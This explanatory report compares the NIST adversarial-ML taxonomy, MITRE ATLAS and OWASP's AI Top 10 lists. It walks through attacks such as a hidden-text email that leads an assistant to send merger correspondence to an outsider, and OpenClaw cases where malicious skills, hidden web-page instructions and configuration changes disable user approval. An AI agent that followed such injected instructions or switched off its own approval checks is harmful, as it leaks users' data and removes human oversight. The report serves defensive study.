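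Formal verification uses logical methods to check that a network's output stays the same for every input in a given range. It gives strong assurances for small networks, but it is slow, supports only some mathematical operations, and doesn't yet scale to the large models in use.

A diagram in the report shows the resulting trade-off, with accuracy on one axis and adversarial robustness on the other. Each achievable model is a point in a "feasible region". The outer edge of the region is the Pareto front, where no change can improve one property without harming the other. A model inside the region is inefficient, because another model does better on one property and no worse on the other.

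Suppose model A classifies 95% of ordinary images and 40% of attacked images correctly, model B 90% and 60%, and model C 90% and 40%. Nobody should choose C, because A is more accurate and just as robust. The diagram doesn't show whether A or B is the better choice. A company that sorts holiday photos would probably choose A, and a border agency might choose B. Vassilev and colleagues leave that decision to the organisation.

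Privacy has a similar trade-off. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. The parameter *ε*, unrelated to the *ε* used for noise above, sets this limit. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^*ε*. Differential privacy protects against membership inference and data reconstruction but offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the data.

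A small *ε* gives strong privacy but reduces accuracy, so practitioners often choose a large one. The 2020 US Census release used *ε* = 19.61, which allows a factor of about 330 million. A bound that loose means very little by itself, but the analysis behind such bounds often assumes the worst case, and the real leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the leakage as well, for instance by planting easily recognisable records in the training data and checking whether they appear in the model's output.

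No current defence stops every prompt injection technique, so the NIST report suggests designing applications on the assumption that a model exposed to untrusted text may follow instructions in it. One option is to use several models with different permissions.

### What the mathematics rules out

Some of the limits are theorems, and a lot depends on their assumptions.

Detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs may be as hard as classifying them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's proof that designing such a detector is equivalent to designing a robust classifier, which is inherently difficult. The 2023 edition says the equivalence holds "up to computational complexity and a factor of 2 in the robustness radius", a qualification that the 2025 edition omits. The robustness radius is the largest change that a system can withstand, so the detector and the classifier may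 differ by a factor of two in the changes they can handle. Turning one into the other may also take an impractical amount of computing, so a fast detector could exist even where no fast robust classifier does.

Rejecting inputs that look unlike the training data also has a limit. The NIST taxonomy cites an impossibility result for detecting such inputs when they overlap with ordinary data. Detection may still be possible where the two are well separated, but attackers have a strong incentive to choose inputs from the overlap.

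Vassilev and colleagues report a finding that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that can trigger it. The finding assumes that training has reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. This usually holds, because a language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. However, the finding as they state it concerns only whether such prompts exist, and finding one could be easy or hopeless for an attacker. They conclude that testing before release is still worthwhile, because it can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. Organisations that build models with dangerous capabilities, or trust models with high-stakes work, may need other safeguards as well.

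Vassilev has since published a related proof in *IEEE Security and Privacy* that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. According to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, the proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which set limits on what a finite system of rules can prove. Adding a rule to close one gap leaves another. The result covers every finite set of guardrails and every possible prompt, so it doesn't show whether a particular company's guardrails stop half of all attempts or nearly all. Vassilev thinks defenders can still harden a system until attackers have to look for undiscovered flaws.

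Without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor like the one in the poisoned image classifier is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. A patch that always accompanies one class is the kind of clue that a learning algorithm should pick up. The work that proved this also showed that if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, an algorithm can identify the poisoned images and remove them. An attacker who knew about that defence would presumably try to plant a weaker feature.

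### Results that nobody can compare

Even a defence that works is hard to rank against others. Vassilev and colleagues write that results on evasion and poisoning are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. Vassilev and colleagues also want people who propose a defence to make a serious attempt to break it, because new defences so often fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. They acknowledge that such testing is slow and difficult.

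They also want researchers to measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together and plot the results on a Pareto diagram. This would be less misleading than a single score, but it takes more work and won't always show which defence is better, since a new defence may be more robust than an old one but less accurate.

The same edition also names nearly a dozen public benchmarks and testing tools, by SC Media's count. Most of these test generative models against known attacks. HarmBench, for instance, measures how easily a model can be jailbroken. AgentDojo is closer to the email case, since it tests whether data returned by an agent's tools can hijack the agent. Developers can use these tests to compare models, but a good score is little evidence that a model will resist attacks nobody has invented yet.

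### What the authors left out

Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation or society should accept) because it depends on the application. They also deliberately do not address how organisations should decide whether to develop or use an AI system, given the attacks and the weak defences. A hospital could therefore use the taxonomy to list the attacks on a diagnostic model, but would get no guidance on whether to use the model.

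The NIST taxonomy gives agents only two paragraphs of their own, plus some scattered remarks. It says that agents are open to many of the attacks on other generative systems, and that the consequences can be worse because agents act through tools. It also describes security research on agents as being in its early stages, which was reasonable in March 2025 but quickly became dated. The limited coverage of agents shows in the email case, where none of the five dimensions records the facts the company could most easily change, such as which tools the assistant had and whether it needed the employee's approval to send a message.

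Finally, the taxonomy excludes attacks on the platforms that run AI systems, which it leaves to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. It also leaves open how developers should combine defences against adversarial machine learning with good software practice, and whether some threats belong to neither field. The email attack crosses this boundary because the hidden text exploited the model, but the permission to send mail was an ordinary software decision. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to address part of the problem by adapting its general incident-response guide for AI and writing guidance on incidents involving agents.

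## How does MITRE ATLAS describe an attack from start to finish?

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks, while ATLAS breaks an attack into the steps the attacker takes. As in ATT&CK, each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at one stage. The columns run roughly in the order of an intrusion, from Reconnaissance (learning about the target) to Impact (doing the damage). Each tactic has techniques, which are ways of reaching that goal, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

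Every entry has a number, such as AML.T0051 for LLM Prompt Injection and AML.T0051.001 for its sub-technique covering instructions that arrive in outside content. In its July 2026 data file, MITRE also gives each technique a description, a label for the strength of the evidence, and tags for the systems it affects: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise", which covers an organisation's ordinary IT. MITRE links the techniques to defences, which it calls mitigations, and to case studies. Each case study describes one incident or experiment as a sequence of steps, with a tactic and a technique for each step.

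### Two columns that ATT&CK lacks

The two tactics with no counterpart in ATT&CK are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model. The attacker may be a paying customer who doesn't need to break in, unlike a network intruder. The techniques range from using a product that contains a model, to querying the model's programming interface, to having a complete copy of the model. Another technique is access to the physical place where a system collects its data. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has this kind of access to a car's sign classifier without touching a computer.

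In AI Attack Staging, the attacker tailors an attack to a particular model. NIST gives evasion a single number, but an analyst using ATLAS might split an attack through a substitute model into four steps: Create Proxy AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data, Verify Attack and Evade AI Model. Each step is in principle a chance to catch the attacker, but MITRE warns that attackers can do some of the staging offline, where nobody can see it, and that verification may take very few queries. The victim may have no evidence of the attack until its last step.

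### The merger email as a chain

The email attack from the first section looks like this in ATLAS:

| Tactic | What happens | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | The outsider writes the instructions for the assistant | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| Defense Evasion | The outsider puts them in invisible text | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| Initial Access | The email arrives in the employee's mailbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
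| Execution | The employee asks for a summary, and the model follows the outsider's instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Execution | The model calls the assistant's tools | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Collection | The search tool finds the merger correspondence | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
| Exfiltration | The send-mail tool sends it out of the company | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

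A careful attacker might begin by emailing an organisation's service addresses and studying the replies for signs that an agent manages the inbox, which MITRE describes under Active Scanning. Rehearsing on a similar assistant would also add AI Attack Staging, but the attack can work without it. All the tactics in the table come from ATT&CK, so a security analyst already knows the goals and only has to learn the new ways of reaching them.

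The chain records the tools, which the NIST classification left out, and shows several places where the company could interrupt the attack. A filter for hidden text removes only an optional step, since the outsider's instructions may work just as well in plain business English. But the attack depends on the tool calls, so if the assistant cannot send mail while it is processing a stranger's message, the last step fails even when the model follows the instructions completely.

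Classification still takes some judgement. ATLAS has another sub-technique of prompt injection, called Triggered, in which a user's action or an event inside the victim's systems activates an instruction that may already be there. The employee's request for a summary also fits this description. Two competent analysts could therefore choose different sub-techniques for the same email, so anyone counting incidents would do better to count them by main technique.

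### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE (2026) applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that was spreading quickly. OpenClaw can make decisions and carry out tasks across a user's systems without continuous supervision. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that they download from a public registry. MITRE mapped four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026 and published the results on 9 February.

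In one case, a security researcher found hundreds of control interfaces for the OpenClaw agent exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read the passwords and keys for connected applications in the agent's configuration file, and could use the agent's chat window to gain full control of its container, the sealed-off environment in which it ran.

Other researchers published a skill that contained a hidden malicious prompt. They also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, though it is unclear from MITRE's summary how many came from real users. MITRE comments that a skill doesn't have to break the system if it can instruct the system to compromise itself.

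In the third, more conventional case, a user who clicked a malicious link could lose control of the whole machine within milliseconds, because the link led to changes in the agent's settings that let an attacker's commands run outside the container. The flaw has a CVE entry. Finally, the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden instructions made the agent run a script, which added instructions to the agent's future prompts. An attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

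MITRE drew all four cases as paths on one graph and looked for recurring techniques. These included direct and indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation, and modifying the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on. If several attack paths use the same technique, defending against it blocks all of them, so a company with a small security team would sensibly start there.

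The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. Security researchers found or demonstrated all four attacks, and MITRE describes no criminal who used any of them. Researchers choose attacks that make a striking demonstration. A thief who found hundreds of exposed control interfaces might just read the passwords and leave. Four cases can show that a technique works, and perhaps that it is convenient, but not which techniques are "likeliest". MITRE also calls seven of the techniques new and unique to OpenClaw, but says all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere.

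The recommended defences are more useful than the ranking. MITRE pairs most of the techniques with named mitigations, and its explanations identify decisions a developer could change. For example, OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users and third-party skills in one memory without recording the source of each piece. The same agent read untrusted material and carried out powerful actions, and it could delete files or send data out without approval. MITRE's mitigations include restricting tool calls that depend on untrusted data, separating the agent's components, hardening its memory and requiring a person to approve its actions.

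For three techniques, however, the mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation". One of them is modifying the agent's configuration, which is among the recurring techniques that defenders should supposedly tackle first. This gap also weakens human approval as a defence, because in the malicious-link case an attacker could change the configuration so that the agent stopped asking the user for confirmation. A company that relies on human approval therefore has to protect the setting that requires it. An obvious precaution would be to keep such settings where the agent can't write to them, but MITRE had not settled on a mitigation as of February.

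OpenClaw's own developers have since used ATLAS, along with diagrams of how data moves through the system, in *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that the project's community maintains. It covers the agent, its connections to services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the skill marketplace. The project invites outsiders to propose attack chains.

### How much evidence is behind an entry?

ATLAS accepts laboratory results as well as crimes, so a reader needs to know which is which. Since autumn 2025 each technique has had a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three labels by the best evidence available:

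- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The table below counts the labels in the July 2026 data for entries numbered up to AML.T0075. MITRE mostly assigns numbers in order, so the table covers mainly older entries and leaves out many of the agent techniques, which have later numbers.

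| Entries up to AML.T0075 | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 4 | 26 | 32 | 62 |
| – for enterprise IT only | 0 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| – for AI systems | 4 | 21 | 19 | 44 |
| Sub-techniques | 11 | 27 | 20 | 58 |

About half of these techniques have featured in real incidents, but ordinary IT techniques such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts raise that share. MITRE gives the top label to 13 of the 18 techniques that concern only enterprise IT (72%) and to 19 of the 44 that apply to AI systems (43%). The share is probably lower still among agent techniques, since the OpenClaw report gave most of them the middle label.

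The labels on sub-techniques support the old complaint that researchers and criminals favour different methods. ATLAS has five sub-techniques for crafting adversarial data. Three use optimisation, with or without access to the target model, and one inserts the trigger for a backdoor. ATLAS labels these four "demonstrated". Only the fifth, Manual Modification, is labelled "realized". In it, the attacker changes the input by hand and tries again until it works, as the makers of the phishing pages in the first section seem to have done. Likewise, membership inference has a large literature but is labelled only "feasible", while model extraction is "realized". Some of this difference may come from what victims can observe. Someone testing whether a patient's record was in the training data sends queries that look like anyone else's, so a successful attack might never be recorded as an incident.

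A main technique can have a higher label than one of its sub-techniques. Manipulate AI Model and its sub-technique for hiding ordinary malware in a model file are both labeled realized, but the sub-technique for poisoning a model's weights is only labeled demonstrated. LLM Prompt Injection and its direct form are also labeled realized, but the indirect form was still labeled demonstrated in July 2026. A manager who looked up "prompt injection" would therefore conclude that criminals were already carrying out attacks like the merger email, which MITRE labels only as demonstrated. Data theft through an agent's tools was labeled realized by February. MITRE's data also includes a real case in which a malicious tool server stole email from users who had connected it to their agents. Because the victims had installed the tool themselves, the attacker didn't need to inject anything through a message.

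At least one maturity label looks wrong. MITRE added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in April 2026 and marked it "feasible", the lowest level, even though the entry cites several frauds, including a fake video call that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be because "realized" requires an incident that targets an AI-enabled system, and these criminals deceived people. But a bank that filtered the matrix for mature threats would still miss the technique.

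### From 30 techniques to more than 100

When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, the matrix had 30 techniques. By autumn 2025 it had 66, along with 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. According to AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an extract from MITRE's own file, the May 2026 data contained 101 techniques. The catalogue gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 35 in the next eight months.

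EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, gives higher figures of 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which would make it consistent with MITRE's data.

Most of the recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents. In the autumn 2025 release, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise, a term from when chatbots had plug-ins, to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The same release added Zenity's agent techniques, and its additions include ways to read an agent's configuration and collect data through the agent's tools. A month later, MITRE added a tactic called Lateral Movement, which covers an intruder's progress from one system to the next. MITRE describes agents as valuable targets at this stage because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. In early 2026, Zenity helped add a technique in which attackers misuse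 a commercial AI service's programming interface. The technique came from SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants interface, where they could pass for normal AI traffic.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS added a sub-technique for tampering with the template that assembles a model's prompts. Some model files contain this template as well as the weights. An attacker who alters it can insert hidden instructions into every future conversation, and a defender who compares the weights with the originals will find no difference.

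Growth in the catalogue doesn't necessarily mean that the threat has grown. Some additions are techniques that MITRE carried over from ATT&CK, such as Masquerading, and others split an existing technique into narrower ones. Cost Harvesting, which means running up a victim's computing bill, has been in the catalogue since 2021. In March 2026 MITRE gave it three sub-techniques, all rated only as feasible.

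The monthly releases create extra work for anyone who uses the names in their own records. The February report on OpenClaw includes a technique called Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, which appears in the July data as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application. Publish Poisoned Datasets was a technique in May, but by July it had become a sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with a new number. The July description of generative AI tools also contains template code where a link should be. These are small faults, but a company that tagged its incidents in spring would have had to revise some of the tags by summer. MITRE's ATLAS team is evidently aware of the problem, since it keeps its own copy of ATT&CK Sync, a tool that helps organisations bring version changes into their internal systems.

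### What a defender gets, and still lacks

Critics of ATLAS are broadly right that it only follows attacks somebody has already documented, but these include attacks known only from research. Cost Harvesting was in the catalogue for five years with only research to support it, so a company that read the matrix in 2021 had early warning of an attack that MITRE still hasn't recorded in the wild. The delay can also be short, as with the OpenClaw report, which came six days after the last case. An attack that nobody has published or reported will still be missing, and a company that treats the matrix as a complete checklist will not find it.

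ATLAS links each of its mitigations to the techniques it addresses, but many of them are closer to advice than to controls an auditor could check. "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data" is much the same as David C's advice, and just as hard to audit. "Generative AI Guardrails" is listed against about half of the techniques in the OpenClaw table, including every form of prompt injection. Microsoft's Copilot had guardrails of this kind, and the email described in the first section got past them. A link between a technique and a mitigation means that the defence is relevant, but doesn't indicate how often it works.

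MITRE's other resources don't yet fill the gap. D3FEND, its separate catalogue of defensive techniques, includes some entries imported from ATLAS. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through "artifacts", which are files, processes and other objects. But its page for *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* lists no artifacts and has a request for readers to contribute some.

Detection is a further problem. Hirschberg (2026) argues in *MITRE ATLAS for AI Agent Attack Detection* that a list of what attackers want is organised differently from a detection programme, which depends on where the defender can look. Someone has to work out which logs or system events would reveal each technique. For some techniques there may be none, because software that monitors a running system cannot detect an attacker tampering with training data months earlier. Hirschberg co-founded ARMO, which sells this kind of monitoring,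 but a comparison with ATT&CK supports the point. MITRE has done much of this work for ATT&CK, whose October 2026 edition has 703 detection strategies for enterprise networks. MITRE's 2025 tally for ATLAS lists no equivalent.

The objection that ATLAS gives no likelihoods is the hardest to answer. MITRE uses maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood", and Cunningham and Dotter present the website's new maturity filter as a way to set priorities. But the label shows only whether something has happened at least once, so a technique that one group used in 2016 is "realized" just like one that thousands of criminals use every day. The label also applies to the whole world, while a company's risk depends on its own systems, so a realized attack on malware detectors is irrelevant to a firm that has none. The filter is a reasonable way to decide what to read first. To put a number on its risk,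 a company would need to know how many incidents have occurred and how many systems were exposed, and ATLAS has neither figure.

Emulation could partly make up for this. In an emulation exercise, defenders run the steps of a known attack against their own systems to see which step fails. The company with the email assistant could then learn whether its own safeguards stop the chain, which matters more to it than how common such emails are worldwide. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project has produced guidance and outlines for these exercises, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and that the scripts let testers swap in different models. In May 2026, the code's public release and its integration with Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating simulated attacks, were still planned.

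### Where ATLAS ends and ATT&CK begins

For several years, ATT&CK covered network intrusions and ATLAS covered attacks on AI. An analyst could use both to describe one incident, with ATT&CK for the theft of a password and ATLAS for the poisoning of a model. MITRE supports this by linking 17 of the 62 ATLAS techniques up to AML.T0075 to matching entries in ATT&CK.

The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK, version 20, complicates the division between ATT&CK and ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques for enterprise networks, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The intruders in that campaign used AI as a tool, so it fits naturally in ATT&CK. But ATLAS also has entries in which AI is the attacker's tool and no AI system is the victim, such as deepfake phishing and the use of language models to trick people into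 revealing passwords. SesameOp is also hard to place, because its operators used an AI company's service to pass messages, without attacking or manipulating a model.

ATLAS and ATT&CK differ more clearly in the evidence they require. ATT&CK covers only what real adversaries have done, so a merger email that only researchers have sent belongs in ATLAS alone. If a criminal group sent one as part of a larger break-in, the case would qualify for both catalogues. As more ATLAS techniques are labelled "realized", more of them will also meet ATT&CK's standard, and MITRE will have to either duplicate entries or move them.

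The tactics that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK have also begun to differ. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, according to the version 19 notes in its *Updates* (2026). The July data for ATLAS still had the single tactic and referred to its old ATT&CK number. An analyst combining the two catalogues that summer would have had to decide by hand which of the two new tactics covered the invisible text in the merger email.

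## How does OWASP decide which risks come first?

OWASP's Top 10 lists are meant for developers who have a product to ship and a few days to spend on security. These developers need to know where to begin, and a catalogue of more than 100 techniques is little help with that. For each list, OWASP picks ten risks, ranks them, and gives each one a description, some attack scenarios and a set of mitigations. The programming podcast Talk Python calls the original list, which covers web applications, an "awareness document", and OWASP doesn't try to include every attack in it.

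OWASP has written three such lists for AI: one for applications built on large language models (LLMs), one for agents, and an older one for machine learning in general. The LLM list is the best known, and its third edition came out on 4 August 2026.

### The 2026 list for language models

| Rank | Risk | What it means | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
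| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes personal, confidential or proprietary data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A third-party model, dataset or software package brings in a flaw or a tampered part | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with the training data or the model | 4 |
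| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on output that is credible but wrong | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other text meant only for the model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that finds documents for the model leak or corrupt their content | 8 |
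| 10 | Improper output handling | Software passes the model's output to a browser, database or other program without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, from tenth to sixth, because practitioners now worry more about cost. An attacker can trigger expensive computation for almost nothing, and a single request to an agent can turn into hundreds of operations. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Constantin (2026) explains in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that this entry covers the tools and credentials a model can reach, not what it writes. The assistant in the merger email is an example, since it could send mail to anyone while reading a stranger's message.

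Improper output handling fell from fifth to last. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that it dropped only because everything above it had become more urgent. He may be right, but the ranks don't show whether he is. Hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses each fell one place and still overtook output handling, so it may worry people less than it did.

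Ranks from different years are also hard to compare because OWASP keeps changing what the entries cover. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio. Hidden context exposure, formerly "system prompt leakage", now covers descriptions of the model's tools and other background text as well as the developer's instructions. Output handling now also covers programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer, which can let data leave an application without a click.

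*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading of the document for Taiwanese developers, reports that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, after the new edition had come out. Developers relying on that page would have seen excessive agency ranked sixth.

### A vote, checked against incidents

OWASP based the earlier editions on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, it gave the vote a weight of 75% and took the other 25% from records of real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers that identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that for the first time in three years there was enough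 data to affect the decision.

The project leaders kept the vote dominant so that one noisy year of data would not overturn practitioners' judgement. They say the data's quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

Much less is public about the voters. In its announcement, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" but does not give an exact number or a breakdown by employer or country. It advertises more than 30,000 members, but these are LinkedIn members, and the figure does not show who voted. The makeup of the group matters because people who sell protection against a risk may rank it higher than people who are only exposed to it.

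The weights don't fully explain the order either. The simplest way to combine the two sources would be to average each risk's ranks and put the lowest score first:

score = 0.75 × (rank in the vote) + 0.25 × (rank by incidents)

The formula fits the result for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. If those ranks were ninth and first, its score would be 7.0, and it did finish seventh. But the formula fails for prompt injection. Practitioners voted it first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Its incident rank was therefore eleventh at best, which makes its score at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked about the same in the vote and by incidents, would score about 2 and take first place instead.

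OWASP therefore probably combined something other than ranks, such as scores that reflect how far one risk beat another, or else adjusted the result by judgement. Such an adjustment would not be improper. In *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science*, Miessler argues that OWASP's lists have always been produced by a few experts with limited data and a spreadsheet, that the results are usually good, and that OWASP should be open about this method.

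OWASP has had better data for its web list than for its language-model list. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data* reports that 23 contributors supplied results covering about 114,000 applications for the 2017 edition, so OWASP could calculate the share of applications that had each flaw. The incident records for language models don't allow a similar calculation, because nobody knows how many applications were exposed to each risk. A risk with many incidents may be especially dangerous, or it may just affect a widely used kind of product.

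### Why do so few prompt injections appear in the records?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection attacks recorded in a public database to a "defense effect". By this explanation, security teams work hard to block prompt injection, so few attacks succeed and get recorded, and the count understates the risk. Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the risk.

A count of recorded incidents is the product of several quantities:

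recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share made public × share labelled as prompt injection

On OWASP's account the success rate is low, whereas if practitioners overrate the risk, attackers make few serious attempts. Suppose attackers make a million attempts and 0.1% succeed, or make 10,000 attempts and 10% succeed. Either way, 1,000 attacks succeed, and if one in ten becomes public under the right label, there are 100 records. The damage so far is about the same, but if defenders in the first case relaxed and the success rate rose to 10%, 100,000 attacks would succeed. A low count of public records is therefore compatible with a good reason to keep spending on defence, though it isn't evidence for one.

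The LLMail-Inject contest gives OWASP's explanation some support, since under 1% of submissions got past live defences and did what the contestants wanted. Other evidence fits less well. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and a single email got past Copilot's safeguards. If defences are keeping the numbers down, they are probably outside the model, such as the limits companies place on its permissions.

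OWASP's reasoning is also flawed because it could justify a high rank for any risk, since few incidents would mean that the defences work and many would mean that the danger is real. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure has plenty of incidents. The security-testing company Invicti goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by saying that low counts mean "the defenses are working". That doesn't follow, because the counts would be just as low if hardly anyone attacked.

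One argument that OWASP overrates attacks such as prompt injection concerns who votes on the ranking. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io argues that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, while many recorded failures involve none. MITRE's ATLAS provides some independent support, since it still labeled indirect prompt injection only "demonstrated" in July 2026. But MITRE also relies on disclosures from victims and researchers, so both records would miss a well-hidden attack.

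The labels may also explain part of the gap. A company hit by the merger attack notices that its correspondence has leaked but may never find the email that caused the leak. Its report would then count towards sensitive information disclosure. A flaw whose cause is known can also be filed under another name, as when Spain's cybersecurity institute listed the Copilot flaw as command injection. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label, many prompt injections could be in the data under other headings.

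Nobody appears to have tested these explanations against each other. The easiest first step would be for OWASP to reread a sample of its 6,639 records and note each incident's original cause separately from the damage. If many of the leaks began with an injection, that would explain part of the gap without assuming good defences.

Providers could also publish how many injection attempts they block and how many get through. Large numbers of blocked attempts would favour OWASP's explanation, if providers could tell criminals' attempts from those of researchers and curious users. Researchers could avoid some of that difficulty by exposing realistic but weakly defended email assistants as decoys. If practitioners are right about the threat, criminals should attack the decoys before long. Insurers could compare clients with strong and weak defences, since OWASP's explanation implies that the weakly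 defended ones suffer many more successful attacks.

Misinformation has the opposite gap, with many incidents and few votes. OWASP argues that it should be taken seriously because other software acts on the model's output, so a wrong answer now often becomes a wrong action. In one of Invicti's examples, a coding assistant files an urgent ticket for a security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The lost time matters, but a simple count of incidents would give it the same weight as the loss of the merger correspondence.

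The choice of databases also affects the ranking. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched the 2025 list to CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, and found no direct equivalent for misinformation. Vulnerability databases sort their entries by CWE, so they are unlikely to contain many cases of misinformation. Most cases presumably come from the database of AI harms, and misinformation would have ranked lower if OWASP had drawn fewer records from that database.

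### Separate lists for agents and for older models

OWASP first published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its separate LLM list covers models that are one component of an application. Once a model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger events in other systems, OWASP treats it as an actor and moves its risks to the agentic list.

The agentic entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, give much more detail on agents than the NIST taxonomy does. Several cover the parts of an agent that an attacker can use against its owner: its goals, tools, identity and privileges, supply chain, ability to run code, and memory. Others cover insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and people's misplaced trust in what an agent tells them. The last entry, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended purpose.

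The merger email would probably count as goal hijacking and tool misuse on this list, but it fits the LLM list just as well. The boundary between the two is hard to defend, because the LLM list is meant for components and yet its third entry is about models with too many tools. OWASP handles the overlap with cross-references, and Invicti advises anyone with an agent to use both lists. Mend.io makes the more practical suggestion of asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to. The answers show how much damage the component could do, whichever list it belongs on.

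OWASP's entry on agency concerns functions and permissions that an AI system's job doesn't require. Some practitioners disagree with OWASP's approach. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. This is a fair objection to blanket restrictions on agents, but permission to forward mail to strangers wouldn't help an assistant that summarises mail to repair itself.

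The Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers older kinds of system, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors. It begins with input manipulation, OWASP's name for evasion, and includes data poisoning, membership inference and model theft. According to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an unsigned reference page, the list is dormant at draft version 0.3. A bank that wants to protect a fraud detector therefore has only an unfinished list to start from. Criminals still attack such systems, as the cropped and blurred phishing pages showed.

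### Ten unlike things in one order

The 2026 edition contains a diagram that undercuts its ranking. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the diagram as a target with the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system (prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning). The middle ring contains risks that make an attack worse (excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling). The centre contains the damage (disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation).

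The merger email passes through all three rings. The attack enters by prompt injection, excessive agency lets the assistant send the email, and the result is disclosure of sensitive information. The top three risks on the list can therefore be parts of one attack, so ranking them against each other partly means comparing causes with their consequences.

Eric sensibly concludes from the diagram that no single order of repair suits everyone. A team should first decide which kind of damage it can least tolerate, then trace that damage back to the risks that lead to it. A law firm would start with disclosure, and the owner of a free public chatbot might start with consumption. The drawback is that many developers turn to a Top 10 to avoid this kind of analysis.

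The entries also overlap. Singh and colleagues matched both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage in the 2025 list to the same CWE weakness, the exposure of sensitive information. When OWASP relied on votes alone, this overlap mostly just made the list less tidy. Now that incidents affect the ranking, a password leaked from a hidden prompt could count toward either entry, so the rule for assigning incidents to entries could change the order.

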